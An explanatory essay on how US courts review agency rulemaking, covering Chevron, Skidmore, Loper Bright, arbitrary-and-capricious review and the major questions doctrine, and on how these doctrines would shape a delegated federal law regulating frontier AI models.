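# How US courts limit agency discretion, and what that means for delegated AI regulation

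## How Congress gives power to agencies and how courts check its use

Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies write most of the detailed rules to carry them out. An agency can make rules only under a delegation, which is a legislature's grant of power to an executive body to make binding rules or decisions under a statute. People and companies that object to a rule can sue, and federal judges decide whether the agency stayed within the grant and used it properly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has changed several of the tests judges apply, and those tests will govern any attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through a broad federal law followed by agency rules.

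### Why a legislature might leave AI rules to an agency

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI systems usually target frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. Because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design, legislators often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, which makes the threshold easy to apply. But as training methods improve, developers can achieve the same abilities with less computation, so a threshold that Congress fixed in one year can miss dangerous models a few years later.

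A framework statute is one way around this. It states goals, principles and duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to later rules. For example, Congress might order developers of frontier models to manage severe risks and let an agency decide which models the law covers, which tests to run and when to revise numerical thresholds. The agency can hire specialists, and it can amend a rule without waiting for a new law.

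The air-pollution dispute behind the Supreme Court's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984) gives some idea of how much faster agencies can act than Congress. By 1976, many industrial areas had missed a 1975 deadline for clean air. Both chambers of Congress passed bills in response, but the Senate rejected the compromise text, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) filled the gap with a ruling that December. Congress did not pass a law until 1977. When EPA later wanted to change a central definition in the program, it took seven months, from March to October 1981. But this speed can also make rules less stable. EPA was undoing a rule it had adopted only in August 1980, and in between a new president had taken office but Congress had not changed the statute.

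In early December 2026 the United States still had no general statute on frontier AI. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus among lawmakers and a president opposed to regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would delegate:

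- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, make companies keep within limits on how fast their models gain capabilities.

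Even the SAFE AI Act would be slow, because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem.

Meanwhile, the leading AI companies had agreed in an accord with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration was also running a de facto licensing system for AI models under an unpublished framework. California, New York and Illinois had enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Federal agencies that wanted to make legally binding demands had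 to rely on older statutes, which Congress wrote to address other problems.

### One rule, from statute to lawsuit

EPA's 1981 rule went through every stage that a contested AI rule would, and it led to the most cited decision in American administrative law.

Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, states whose air fell short of national standards had to require permits for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. Permits were expensive to get because, among other conditions, the new source had to meet the lowest emission rate achievable for its type. Congress did not settle whether a "source" was a whole factory or each large piece of equipment inside it. In August 1980 EPA adopted both definitions, so a company needed a permit if emissions rose significantly at the plant as a whole or at any one major unit.

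On March 12, 1981, EPA proposed to count only the whole plant as a "source." (The Supreme Court's opinion later misdated the proposal to August.) The notice in the Federal Register (1981), the government's daily journal of proposed and final rules, gave the example of a plant with three units, each able to emit about 400 tons of pollution a year. The owners expand one unit, adding 70 tons a year, and cut another unit's emissions by the same amount. Under the 1980 rule, the expanded unit would need a permit because the cut happened at a different "source." Under the proposal, it would not need one because the plant's total emissions would not change. Lawyers called this the bubble concept because it treated the plant as if it were under a dome and regulators measured only what came out of the top.

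EPA conceded in the notice that the act contained no explicit answer and that the choice was a judgment about how best to carry out the law. It argued mainly that the 1980 rule could slow air cleanup, because a company facing a permit process for every new unit might keep its older, dirtier ones running. It added that a single definition would be simpler and that states would still have to show progress toward the national standards.

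The public had until April 13 to respond. EPA received 81 comments, according to law professor Richard Pierce's *What Actually Happened in Chevron*, published in Notice & Comment. Nobody disputed the economic benefits. Opponents argued that areas with dirty air would improve faster if states could refuse permits for individual units. EPA answered the criticisms in detail and issued the final rule on October 14, 1981, which let each state keep the stricter definition.

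The Natural Resources Defense Council and two other groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Chevron, General Motors and several industry associations joined the case on EPA's side, and the doctrine of deference to agencies was later named after Chevron. Judge Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion striking down the rule (Ginsburg 1982). The court's earlier decisions had allowed the bubble in programs to keep clean air clean but not in programs to improve dirty air, such as this one. In June 1984 the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–0, with three justices not taking part.

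### Four questions for a court

Most challenges to federal rules are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how most federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The act made the sequence that EPA followed standard for rulemaking: publish a proposal, take comments, then issue a final rule with an explanation. It also lists separate grounds on which a court may set aside an agency's action. *After Chevron*, by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, sets out these grounds, and the main ones can be stated as four questions.

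| Question | Doctrine that goes with it | If the agency loses |
|---|---|---|
| Did Congress give the agency this power? | Chevron deference (1984 to 2024), Skidmore weight, the major questions doctrine | The agency must narrow the rule or get a new statute |
| Was Congress allowed to give it? | The nondelegation doctrine | Congress must rewrite the grant |
| Did the agency follow the procedure? | The APA's rulemaking requirements | The agency can start again and may reach the same rule |
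| Was its choice reasoned? | Arbitrary-and-capricious review | The agency can try again with better reasons or evidence, or choose differently |

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency or president claiming an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its legislative power, so a statute must give the agency some guidance, which lawyers call an intelligible principle.

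A challenger can defeat a rule by winning on any one question, but the right-hand column matters a good deal for AI because the delay depends on which question the agency loses. An agency that skipped the comment period loses perhaps a year, while one that never had the power to issue the rule has to go back to Congress, which may take many years to act, if it acts at all.

### Chevron's two steps

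The dispute over the bubble policy was whether the Clean Air Act gave EPA the power to use a plantwide definition. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, divided that into two questions.

At step one, the judge uses the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as the text and the legislative history, to find out whether Congress "has directly spoken to the precise question at issue." If it has, its answer binds both the judge and the agency, and the inquiry ends. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, the judge moves to step two and decides whether the agency's reading is permissible. It does not have to be the only permissible reading, or the one the judge would have picked.

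Stevens found no answer at step one. One provision set the threshold for a "major" source at 100 tons a year without clarifying what counted as a "source." Another defined a stationary source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits pollution. The environmental groups read each noun separately, so that a single building inside a plant could be a source. Stevens thought the list could just as reasonably describe any integrated operation that pollutes, including an entire plant. The committee reports and floor debates contained nothing on the bubble but showed that Congress wanted both cleaner air and room for economic growth. EPA's reading passed step two because the agency reasonably explained how a plantwide definition would serve both aims.

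The groups also argued that EPA deserved no deference after reversing itself within a year. Stevens disagreed, writing that an agency has to keep reconsidering its policy and that EPA's varying definitions suggested the word was flexible. He also gave practical reasons for leaving the choice to the agency, which were that the program was technical, judges are not experts in it, and an agency works under an elected president while federal judges are not accountable to voters.

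The weakest point in this reasoning is probably its account of why Congress left the gap. Stevens wrote that Congress may have wanted EPA to strike the balance, may not have considered the question at this level of detail, or may have failed to find a majority for either side, and he held that the reason made no difference to a court. Yet only the first possibility looks like a grant of power in the ordinary sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes Chevron deference as resting on the assumption that an ambiguity in a statute indicates a delegation. The opinion also did not discuss the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." The Supreme Court relied on that requirement when it overruled Chevron in June 2024.

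It is hard to measure how much the doctrine had mattered in the meantime. Craig (2025) reports in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that more than 18,000 court decisions cited it over forty years. That figure overstates its effect because, as Bamberger and colleagues point out, the doctrine changed the result only where a judge disagreed with the agency's reading but still found it reasonable. In other cases, the agency would have won or lost anyway.

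### Skidmore weight

An older and weaker form of respect for agencies survived the overruling of Chevron. It comes from a wage dispute at a meatpacking plant in Fort Worth, Texas. Seven daytime employees had also agreed to stay in or near the company's fire hall three and a half to four nights a week to answer alarms. Alarms were rare, and the men could sleep or amuse themselves while they waited. They sued for about $77,000 in overtime and related claims, but the lower courts ruled against them, holding that this kind of waiting was not work.

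Congress had left such cases to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator to help enforce the wage law, and he had published a bulletin on waiting time. He thought the men's time on call should count, except for the hours they spent sleeping and eating. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, Jackson (1944) wrote for the Supreme Court that such views do not bind a judge but do carry weight. How much weight depends on how thoroughly the official considered the question, how valid his reasoning is, how consistent the view is with his earlier and later positions, and whatever else gives it "power to persuade." The Court held that waiting time can be working time and sent the case back.

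Under Skidmore an agency has to convince the judge, whereas under Chevron it could win with a reading the judge thought second best. EPA's bubble rule would have been harder to defend under Skidmore. The agency's careful study of the problem would have counted in its favor, but its change of position between August 1980 and March 1981 would have counted against it. An AI regulator that revises its reading of a statute whenever the technology changes would face the same problem.

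### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

Chevron and Skidmore both concern what a statute means. Often, though, the dispute is over how an agency used a power it clearly has. In those cases, the APA requires courts to set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." In practice, a judge checks that the agency's choice was reasoned and that the record supports it, but doesn't decide whether another choice would have been wiser. Answering objections, as EPA did with the bubble comments, helps a rule survive this review. If EPA had ignored the objection that its rule would slow the cleanup of dirty air, the rule would have been vulnerable even if the statute plainly allowed it.

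The 2024 decision left this form of review in place, and Congress can make it apply by expressly giving an agency discretion. Bamberger and colleagues cite a statute that directs EPA to regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary," and another that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define a "substantial safety hazard." Under such laws, the court decides how far the agency's power extends and then checks the agency's reasoning within those limits.

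That difference in drafting could matter a great deal for a frontier AI law. Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency interpreted the term to cover every model trained above a certain amount of computation. A developer could ask a judge to decide independently what the term means, and the agency's view would carry only Skidmore weight. If Congress instead directed the agency to set a compute threshold and revise it each year, the threshold would be a policy choice, and a developer challenging it would have to show that the agency had ignored important evidence or failed to explain its decision.

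## The 2024 Loper Bright decision: courts decide what an unclear statute means

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. Six justices held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, and may not accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. Congress can still openly give a decision to an agency, and judges must respect that choice. Much of the argument since June 2024 has been about how to tell an unclear term from an open grant of discretion.

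### The observer fee

Congress passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act in 1976 to stop overfishing off the American coast. Under the act, eight regional councils write fishery plans, which the National Marine Fisheries Service approves and issues as rules. A plan may require boats to carry an observer who collects data. The act requires three groups to pay for their observers: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific. It caps the fee for the last two groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. The act has no similar terms for Atlantic herring boats.

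The Service once paid for the herring observers itself. In 2020 it issued a rule that shifted much of the cost to the industry. The goal was to have observers on half of the trips by boats with certain permits. If the Service selected a trip but did not assign a government-paid observer, the owner had to hire one. The Service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

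Four family businesses sued in Washington, and the owners of two freezer trawlers sued in Rhode Island. The trawlers stay at sea for 10 to 14 days and catch whatever they find, so their owners could have to pay for a herring observer on a trip that landed no herring. Both groups lost in the trial court and on appeal. The D.C. Circuit thought the act was not "wholly unambiguous" about payment and deferred to the Service. Judge Walker dissented, arguing that Congress had settled the matter by naming the groups that had to pay and omitting herring boats. The First Circuit also ruled for the Service but declined to say whether it did so at Chevron's first or second step.

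The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify Chevron. It sent both cases back without deciding whether the fee was lawful. The vote was 6–3 in the trawler owners' case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, and 6–2 in *Loper Bright*, from which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson recused herself, according to the American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*.

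### Kagan's AI example

The justices heard both cases on January 17, 2024. In the Supreme Court's *Relentless v. Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan guessed that the next big piece of legislation would concern artificial intelligence. She asked the trawler owners' lawyer, Martinez, to imagine a bill full of delegations to a new agency or existing ones. Even that bill, she said, would leave gaps where Congress had not explicitly delegated anything, because "Congress can hardly see a week in the future with respect to this subject." She asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill such a gap once a judge had exhausted the normal techniques of interpretation.

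Kagan thought Congress would want the agency to decide, because the agency's staff would know about AI, whereas the justices did not even know what the questions were. The agency would also have to consult people outside government and report to an elected president. Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describe agencies' ability to "know things" as the main justification that Kagan and like-minded thinkers offer. In this exchange, though, she gave political accountability about as much weight as expertise.

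Martinez replied that Congress had to set the rules for AI and could give agencies some discretion over policy, but that interpreting the law was the courts' job. He agreed that judges should not make policy about AI or anything else. This answer only works if one can tell legal questions from policy questions, and the justices spent much of the morning on that distinction. Martinez gave the example of a statute that lets an agency pick red, blue or green. The agency chooses among the three, but a judge decides whether pink counts as red.

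Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a harder example, borrowed from Kagan, of a cholesterol-reducing product that might be a drug or a dietary supplement. She suggested that the meaning of "dietary supplement" could be a question of law, while which category a particular product fell into could be a question for the agency. Martinez largely accepted this, provided that courts kept control of the legal part. This was a bigger concession than it may have seemed, because many of the AI questions that Kagan did not want judges to answer, such as whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, look more like the second kind of question than the first.

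The herring fee was a poor example of a technical gap, since deciding who pays an observer doesn't require expertise in marine biology. Martinez asked whether anyone really thought Congress had presumed that the agency would settle that question. Kagan argued that the fee was irrelevant because the justices were choosing a rule for countless policy issues in the decades ahead.

She also asked whether Congress could bring Chevron back by statute. Martinez said no, because that would take interpretive power from the courts. The majority based its decision on the APA, which Congress can amend, and did not adopt his constitutional argument. The Congressional Research Service lists codifying Chevron among Congress's possible responses.

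### Roberts's reading of section 706

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, started from section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." The same section requires judges to defer to agencies on policy and facts. They may set aside a policy choice only if it is arbitrary or capricious, and factual findings from a formal proceeding only if substantial evidence does not support them. Roberts inferred that if Congress had also wanted deference on questions of law, it would have provided a standard for it.

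Roberts supported this with history. From the early 1800s, judges respected an executive official's reading of a statute, especially if officials had adopted it soon after the statute passed and had kept to it, but they did not treat it as binding. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s fit this account less well. The Court accepted a labor board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees" in one, and an agency's conclusion that a coal-burning railroad was not a coal "producer" in the other. Roberts answered that both cases concerned how a term applied to particular facts, and that the Court had not deferred consistently even then.

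Roberts next rejected the assumption that Congress delegates a decision whenever it writes unclearly, since many gaps are accidents. Judges also meet unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency, and there they look for the best reading instead of accepting one side's reading as permissible. Roberts saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency has a view, writing that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." He thought judges could handle technical subjects with help from the parties' briefs and the agency's own explanation.

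Roberts also considered the doctrine unworkable, because judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute had to be before they deferred. At argument, Martinez had cited Judge Silberman, who found most of the statutes in such cases ambiguous, and Judge Kethledge, who never had a case that required him to go past Chevron's first step. The Supreme Court itself had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016.

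His last complaint was that deference let agencies change their minds too easily. Justice Neil Gorsuch had given broadband regulation as an example at argument. The Court had upheld one administration's reading of the communications law under Chevron, the next administration adopted the opposite rule, a third moved back toward the first, and a fourth was considering another reversal. Once the courts have settled on a best reading, an agency can't reverse it, and any change has to come from Congress or the courts.

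### Kagan's dissent

Kagan argued that section 706 sets no standard for reviewing legal questions. She said that a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable still decides a question of law. To counter Roberts, she quoted his own 2013 statement that courts respect the section's command when they give Chevron deference.

On the text alone, Kagan's reading seems at least as good as Roberts's. Roberts conceded in a footnote that the section does not expressly require judges to decide legal questions afresh, and he relied instead on what courts had done before 1946. Mila Sohoni, a law professor at Stanford, makes a similar point in *Chevron's Legacy*, quoting the Chevron scholar Thomas Merrill's view that the majority's conclusion "rested on doubtful inferences from the APA."

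Most of the dissent concerns the kinds of questions that remain after a judge has done everything a lawyer can do with a text. Kagan gave several from past cases:

- The Food and Drug Administration regulates proteins as biological products. Does a polymer of amino acids qualify if it has no specific, defined sequence?
- The Fish and Wildlife Service protects "distinct" populations of a species. Are the western gray squirrels of Washington State distinct if they live apart from other gray squirrels but differ little from them genetically?
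- Congress ordered "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. How many sightseeing flights does that allow?

The first two call for scientific knowledge, and the third is a trade-off between competing goals. When a statute leaves questions like these open, Kagan thought, judges need a default rule about who Congress would want to decide them, and the agency was the obvious choice. Congress could always write a different rule into a statute, but as far as she knew, it had done so only twice in the forty years it had known about Chevron.

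The two opinions are probably closer on these examples than their tone suggests. A judge could easily follow Roberts and still treat "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" as leaving the number of flights to the agency. "Distinct" is a harder case because it might be a flexible standard or an ordinary word with a best meaning, and the majority gave judges little help in deciding which.

### What survived

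Courts may still give weight to an agency's interpretation under Skidmore, and Roberts added that it may be especially informative to the extent that it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The many earlier decisions that upheld agency actions under Chevron, including the one on the EPA bubble rule, also still stand. A challenger cannot reopen one merely by pointing out that the court had deferred.

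The discretion that Congress grants in the statute itself matters more for a future AI law. Roberts described several forms of it. Congress may tell an agency to define a term. Federal wage law, for example, exempts workers who provide companionship services to people unable to care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary." Congress may also let an agency "fill up the details" of a program, or regulate within a loose limit such as "appropriate" or "reasonable."

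The judge decides, without deferring to the agency, whether a statute delegates discretion and how far that delegation reaches. Sohoni points out that none of the statutes Chief Justice Roberts cited uses a set phrase to delegate, and that judges who find a delegation must uphold what the agency does within it.

How far this category extends is unclear. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, a report for the pro-regulation Center for Progressive Reform, note that Roberts may have meant his list to be complete or only to give examples. One important uncertainty is whether the category includes the general clause, common in regulatory statutes, that lets an agency make rules to carry out an act. Judkins, a panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, thinks such a clause will not earn deference on its own but can if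 it also gives the agency some discretion. Merrill argues that if the Supreme Court defines the category broadly, agencies will regain much of the discretion they lost with Chevron.

### "Frontier model," drafted two ways

Suppose Congress requires developers to test any "frontier model" for dangerous abilities before release, but doesn't define the term. The agency in charge issues a rule defining it as any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A company sues over the rule because its model is slightly above that threshold but well behind the best systems on the market.

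Under Chevron the agency would probably have won, because the term is unclear and training computation is a reasonable stand-in for ability. Now the judge has to find the best meaning of "frontier model" when Congress passed the act. The evidence might include the rest of the statute, the committee reports and how developers used the phrase at the time. The judge would also read the agency's explanation, and might give real weight to its data on how computation relates to ability. But the judge could still conclude that "frontier" refers to what a model can do compared with its rivals. The rule would then cover models that the act does not, and the company would win. Better data would not change the result, because the agency's mistake was about the law.

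The list of covered models could still change after a court settled the act's meaning. If the best reading is "among the most capable models at the time," the act covers new models as they appear, and whether a particular model belongs in that group looks like the mostly factual question that Barrett described. But the agency would no longer choose the standard for deciding which models are covered. Developers could also face different rules in different places until the Supreme Court took a case, since another court could prefer another reading.

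If Congress added seven words, so that the duty applied to any "frontier model, as defined by the agency by rule," a judge would almost certainly find that Congress had left the definition to the agency, because that wording is very close to the wage-law exemption. The company would then have two arguments left.

The company can argue that the rule goes beyond anything the words "frontier model" could cover. That argument should work against a definition that included email spam filters, the equivalent of Martinez's pink, but it would probably fail against a threshold of 10^26 operations. Or the company can argue that the agency chose badly. The agency would then have to show why it used computation at all, why it set the threshold where it did and why it rejected the alternatives that commenters proposed. If it lost on this ground, it could write a better explanation and try again. It could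 also move the threshold the following year, as long as it gave reasons.

Courts can still strike down a rule when the statute gives the agency discretion, because judges decide the limits of that discretion and can set them narrowly. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes a case, *Union Pacific*, in which an agency had discretion to set rates but lost because the way it set them exceeded that discretion.

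### The record in the lower courts

The same Office of Congressional Workplace Rights outline gives *Restaurant Law Center* as a before-and-after example. A trial court applied Chevron and let a contested Labor Department rule take effect. The appeals court then applied Loper Bright to the same rule and vacated it.

Several researchers have tried to count how often this happens. The earliest count, by Craig, covers the first six months after Loper Bright and includes all 111 federal appeals court decisions that cited it and the 121 district court decisions that seriously engaged with it. The lower courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60 percent of the time. Craig cautions that many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without Loper Bright.

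Goodwin and Holm covered a longer period, about 14 months, and sorted 91 lower-court decisions by the issue that settled each one. They counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the rule was later struck down for another reason.

| What settled the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling made under Chevron | 5 | 5 (100%) |
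| The court found the statute clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The court found that the statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading and considered Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

The gap between the 89 percent figure and the rows around it fits the idea that open grants of discretion protect agencies. Agencies won 31 of the 68 cases (46 percent) that remain after excluding the old precedents and the discretion cases. Whether a court gave Skidmore weight to the agency's view made almost no difference.

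I'd be careful with the 89 percent, however.

It comes from only 18 cases, and a judge who already likes the agency's reading may be quicker to find that Congress granted discretion. Goodwin and Holm list several terms, including "crime of child abuse," that courts could arguably have treated as grants of discretion but did not.

Craig's figures differ from these partly because the two sets count different things. Craig's 84 percent covers only new rules, while the data on the 91 decisions give no separate figure for new rules. An AI regulator would begin by issuing new rules, so Craig's number is the more worrying one for it. But it would be a mistake to apply that number directly to a new AI statute, because an agency's chances depend heavily on what Congress wrote.

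It is harder to establish whether agencies do worse than they did under Chevron. For comparison, Goodwin and Holm use a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, who found that agencies won 77.4 percent of cases under Chevron and 56 percent under Skidmore. That suggests a drop of about 20 percentage points. Before any of these counts appeared, the law professor Cass Sunstein, whom Sohoni quotes, said that a rise of three or four percent in the rate at which courts invalidate agency action would be surprisingly small, and that a rise of thirty or forty percent would be shockingly large. The apparent change is about halfway between those two ranges.

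Win rates are hard to compare across legal regimes, however, because when the rule changes, agencies write different regulations and challengers bring different lawsuits. *Deference Realities* (2026) addresses this problem with a theoretical model of what win rates can reveal and a dataset of about 500,000 published decisions from the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals, classified by language models trained on experts' annotations. It argues that win rates can reveal more than they first appear to. But the 20-point drop comes from comparing two separate studies without correcting for the change in cases, so it can't show how much of the difference Loper Bright caused.

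Advocates on both sides have used the 57 percent figure. In *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, the Center for Progressive Reform complains that courts have been "all over the place" in applying the decision. In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, treats the lower win rate as a sign that judges are doing what the Supreme Court told them to do. The group's *John Chisholm Recounts Loper Bright After Two Years* (2026) excerpts a Wall Street Journal article in which Chisholm says the rate fell from roughly 75 to 60 percent and calls the change evolutionary.

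Government lawyers have been even less alarmed. On the panel covered by Thomson Reuters, Lindsay Clayton of the Justice Department's tax litigation branch said win rates were "pretty consistent." Another department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). Lawyers who defend agencies have some reason to present the record this way, but a 57 percent win rate is also consistent with the second attorney's claim.

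### How much harder technology regulation has become

Kagan predicted that judges would take control of every open question in regulatory law, however much it depended on expertise or policy. Craig worries more narrowly that the decision will hold back agencies trying to apply 20th-century statutes to 21st-century problems. Sohoni, by contrast, argues that the decision could preserve much of agencies' power to develop the programs they run. In *A Year After Loper Bright* (2025), the law firm K&L Gates found no clear swing in either direction and advised readers to look for "Loper loopholes," places where Congress expressly authorized an agency to define terms or fill gaps.

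These positions mostly concern different statutes, so they conflict less than they appear to. Craig's worry is well founded for older laws. If a statute's meaning is fixed on the day it passes, an agency that wants to apply a decades-old term to AI has to persuade a judge that the term already covered it. An agency is in a much better position under a new law with open grants of discretion, and the 16 wins in 18 cases are limited evidence for this.

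Kagan's AI example still points to a real problem, even for a new and carefully written law. Congress can add "as defined by the agency" only to terms it expects to cause trouble, and some terms look harmless when it votes. Suppose an AI act places its duties on the "developer" of a model, and nobody in Congress thinks the word needs defining. Three years later, one company trains a model, a second retrains it to be far more capable, and a third sells the result. If the act doesn't say which of them is the developer, a judge will decide, with the agency's opinion as one piece of evidence. That decision would be stable, since a new administration could not reverse it by issuing a rule, but the agency also could not replace it if the industry changed again and it stopped making sense.

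## The 2026 tariff decision and the major questions doctrine

After Loper Bright, an agency has to convince judges that its reading of an unclear statute is the best one. Even a good reading may fail if the agency claims an extraordinary power, because the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for such powers. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump's emergency tariffs were unlawful, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Those three also disagreed about how it works, so it is unclear what a future AI regulator would have to show.

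### From tobacco to student loans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintained from its inception that it had no authority over tobacco, then reversed itself in 1996 (O'Connor, 2000). The agency relied on its power over "drugs" and "devices." Congress had defined drugs to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body," and nicotine fits that definition easily. The Supreme Court still ruled against the agency, 5–4, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Congress could not have meant to give the agency so much power "in so cryptic a fashion." Congress later passed a law giving the FDA authority over tobacco products, according to the O'Connor Institute.

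Over the next two decades the Court rejected several other agency claims for similar reasons, and in 2022 a majority adopted the name "major questions doctrine." The executive branch lost every case in this table.

| Case | Words in the statute | Power claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "drugs" and "devices" | Regulating tobacco products, and even banning them |
| *Utility Air* (2014) | "air pollutant" | Requiring greenhouse-gas permits for millions of small sources, such as hotels |
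| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halting evictions nationwide during COVID-19 |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Making 84 million people get vaccinated or take weekly tests |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Moving the national power supply away from coal |
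| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | Canceling $430 billion in student loans |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "regulate ... importation" | Imposing tariffs of any size on any country's goods |

In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a section of the Clean Air Act under which EPA picks the "best system of emission reduction" and sets limits on power plants to match. Until 2015, EPA had always chosen measures that made individual plants run more cleanly. Its Clean Power Plan instead defined the best system as a change in the country's whole electricity supply, with coal falling from 38 percent of generation to 27 percent by 2030. No coal plant could have met the new limits by installing equipment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that in an extraordinary case like this an agency needs more than a "merely plausible textual basis." He noted that EPA had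 found the power in a rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such a program.

A year later the Court blocked the Biden administration's plan to cancel student loans. Congress had let the secretary of education "waive or modify" the rules of federal loan programs during a national emergency, and the administration invoked that power because of COVID-19. Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* explains that the majority held the plan failed under ordinary interpretation too, so the doctrine was a second reason for the same result. In her dissent in *Biden v. Nebraska*, Kagan (2023) wrote that the plan might have been a bad idea, but "it was what Congress said." She argued that Congress had given the secretary discretion within a limited area.

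### Two words in an emergency statute

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). If a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, IEEPA lets the president address that threat by acting to "investigate," "block," "regulate," "prohibit" or otherwise act on transactions in foreign property, including imports.

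In early 2025, Trump declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits. He imposed duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10 percent on most goods from China, and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. The rates changed often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued. The government had collected more than $200 billion by the time it lost in court, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

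The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Its defense therefore depended on the words "regulate" and "importation," which appear 16 words apart in the act.

Six justices joined the part of Roberts's opinion that rejected this reading. IEEPA lists many powers but doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and Congress has used words like "duty" whenever it gave presidents tariff power. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not name a statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. Roberts also noted that IEEPA lets a president regulate exports in the same phrase as imports, but the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

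Justice Kagan argued from context that "regulate importation" does not cover tariffs. The act's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction make 99 possible powers, and none of the 98 besides "regulate importation" raises revenue. Reading that phrase to cover tariffs would make it the only one that does, whereas quotas or quarantines would fit with the rest. She added that the government's reading would defeat the limits in ordinary tariff laws, one of which caps a temporary surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days, because a president could avoid them all by declaring an emergency. Justice Jackson, writing separately, relied on committee reports that described the power as one to control or freeze foreign property.

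Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, made a serious historical argument in dissent. President Nixon put a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971. His lawyers defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same words, and an appeals court agreed in 1975. Congress reused the wording in IEEPA in 1977, and Kavanaugh thought anyone paying attention then would have understood it to include tariffs. He also found it odd that, under the majority's ruling, a president could block every import from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on any of them.

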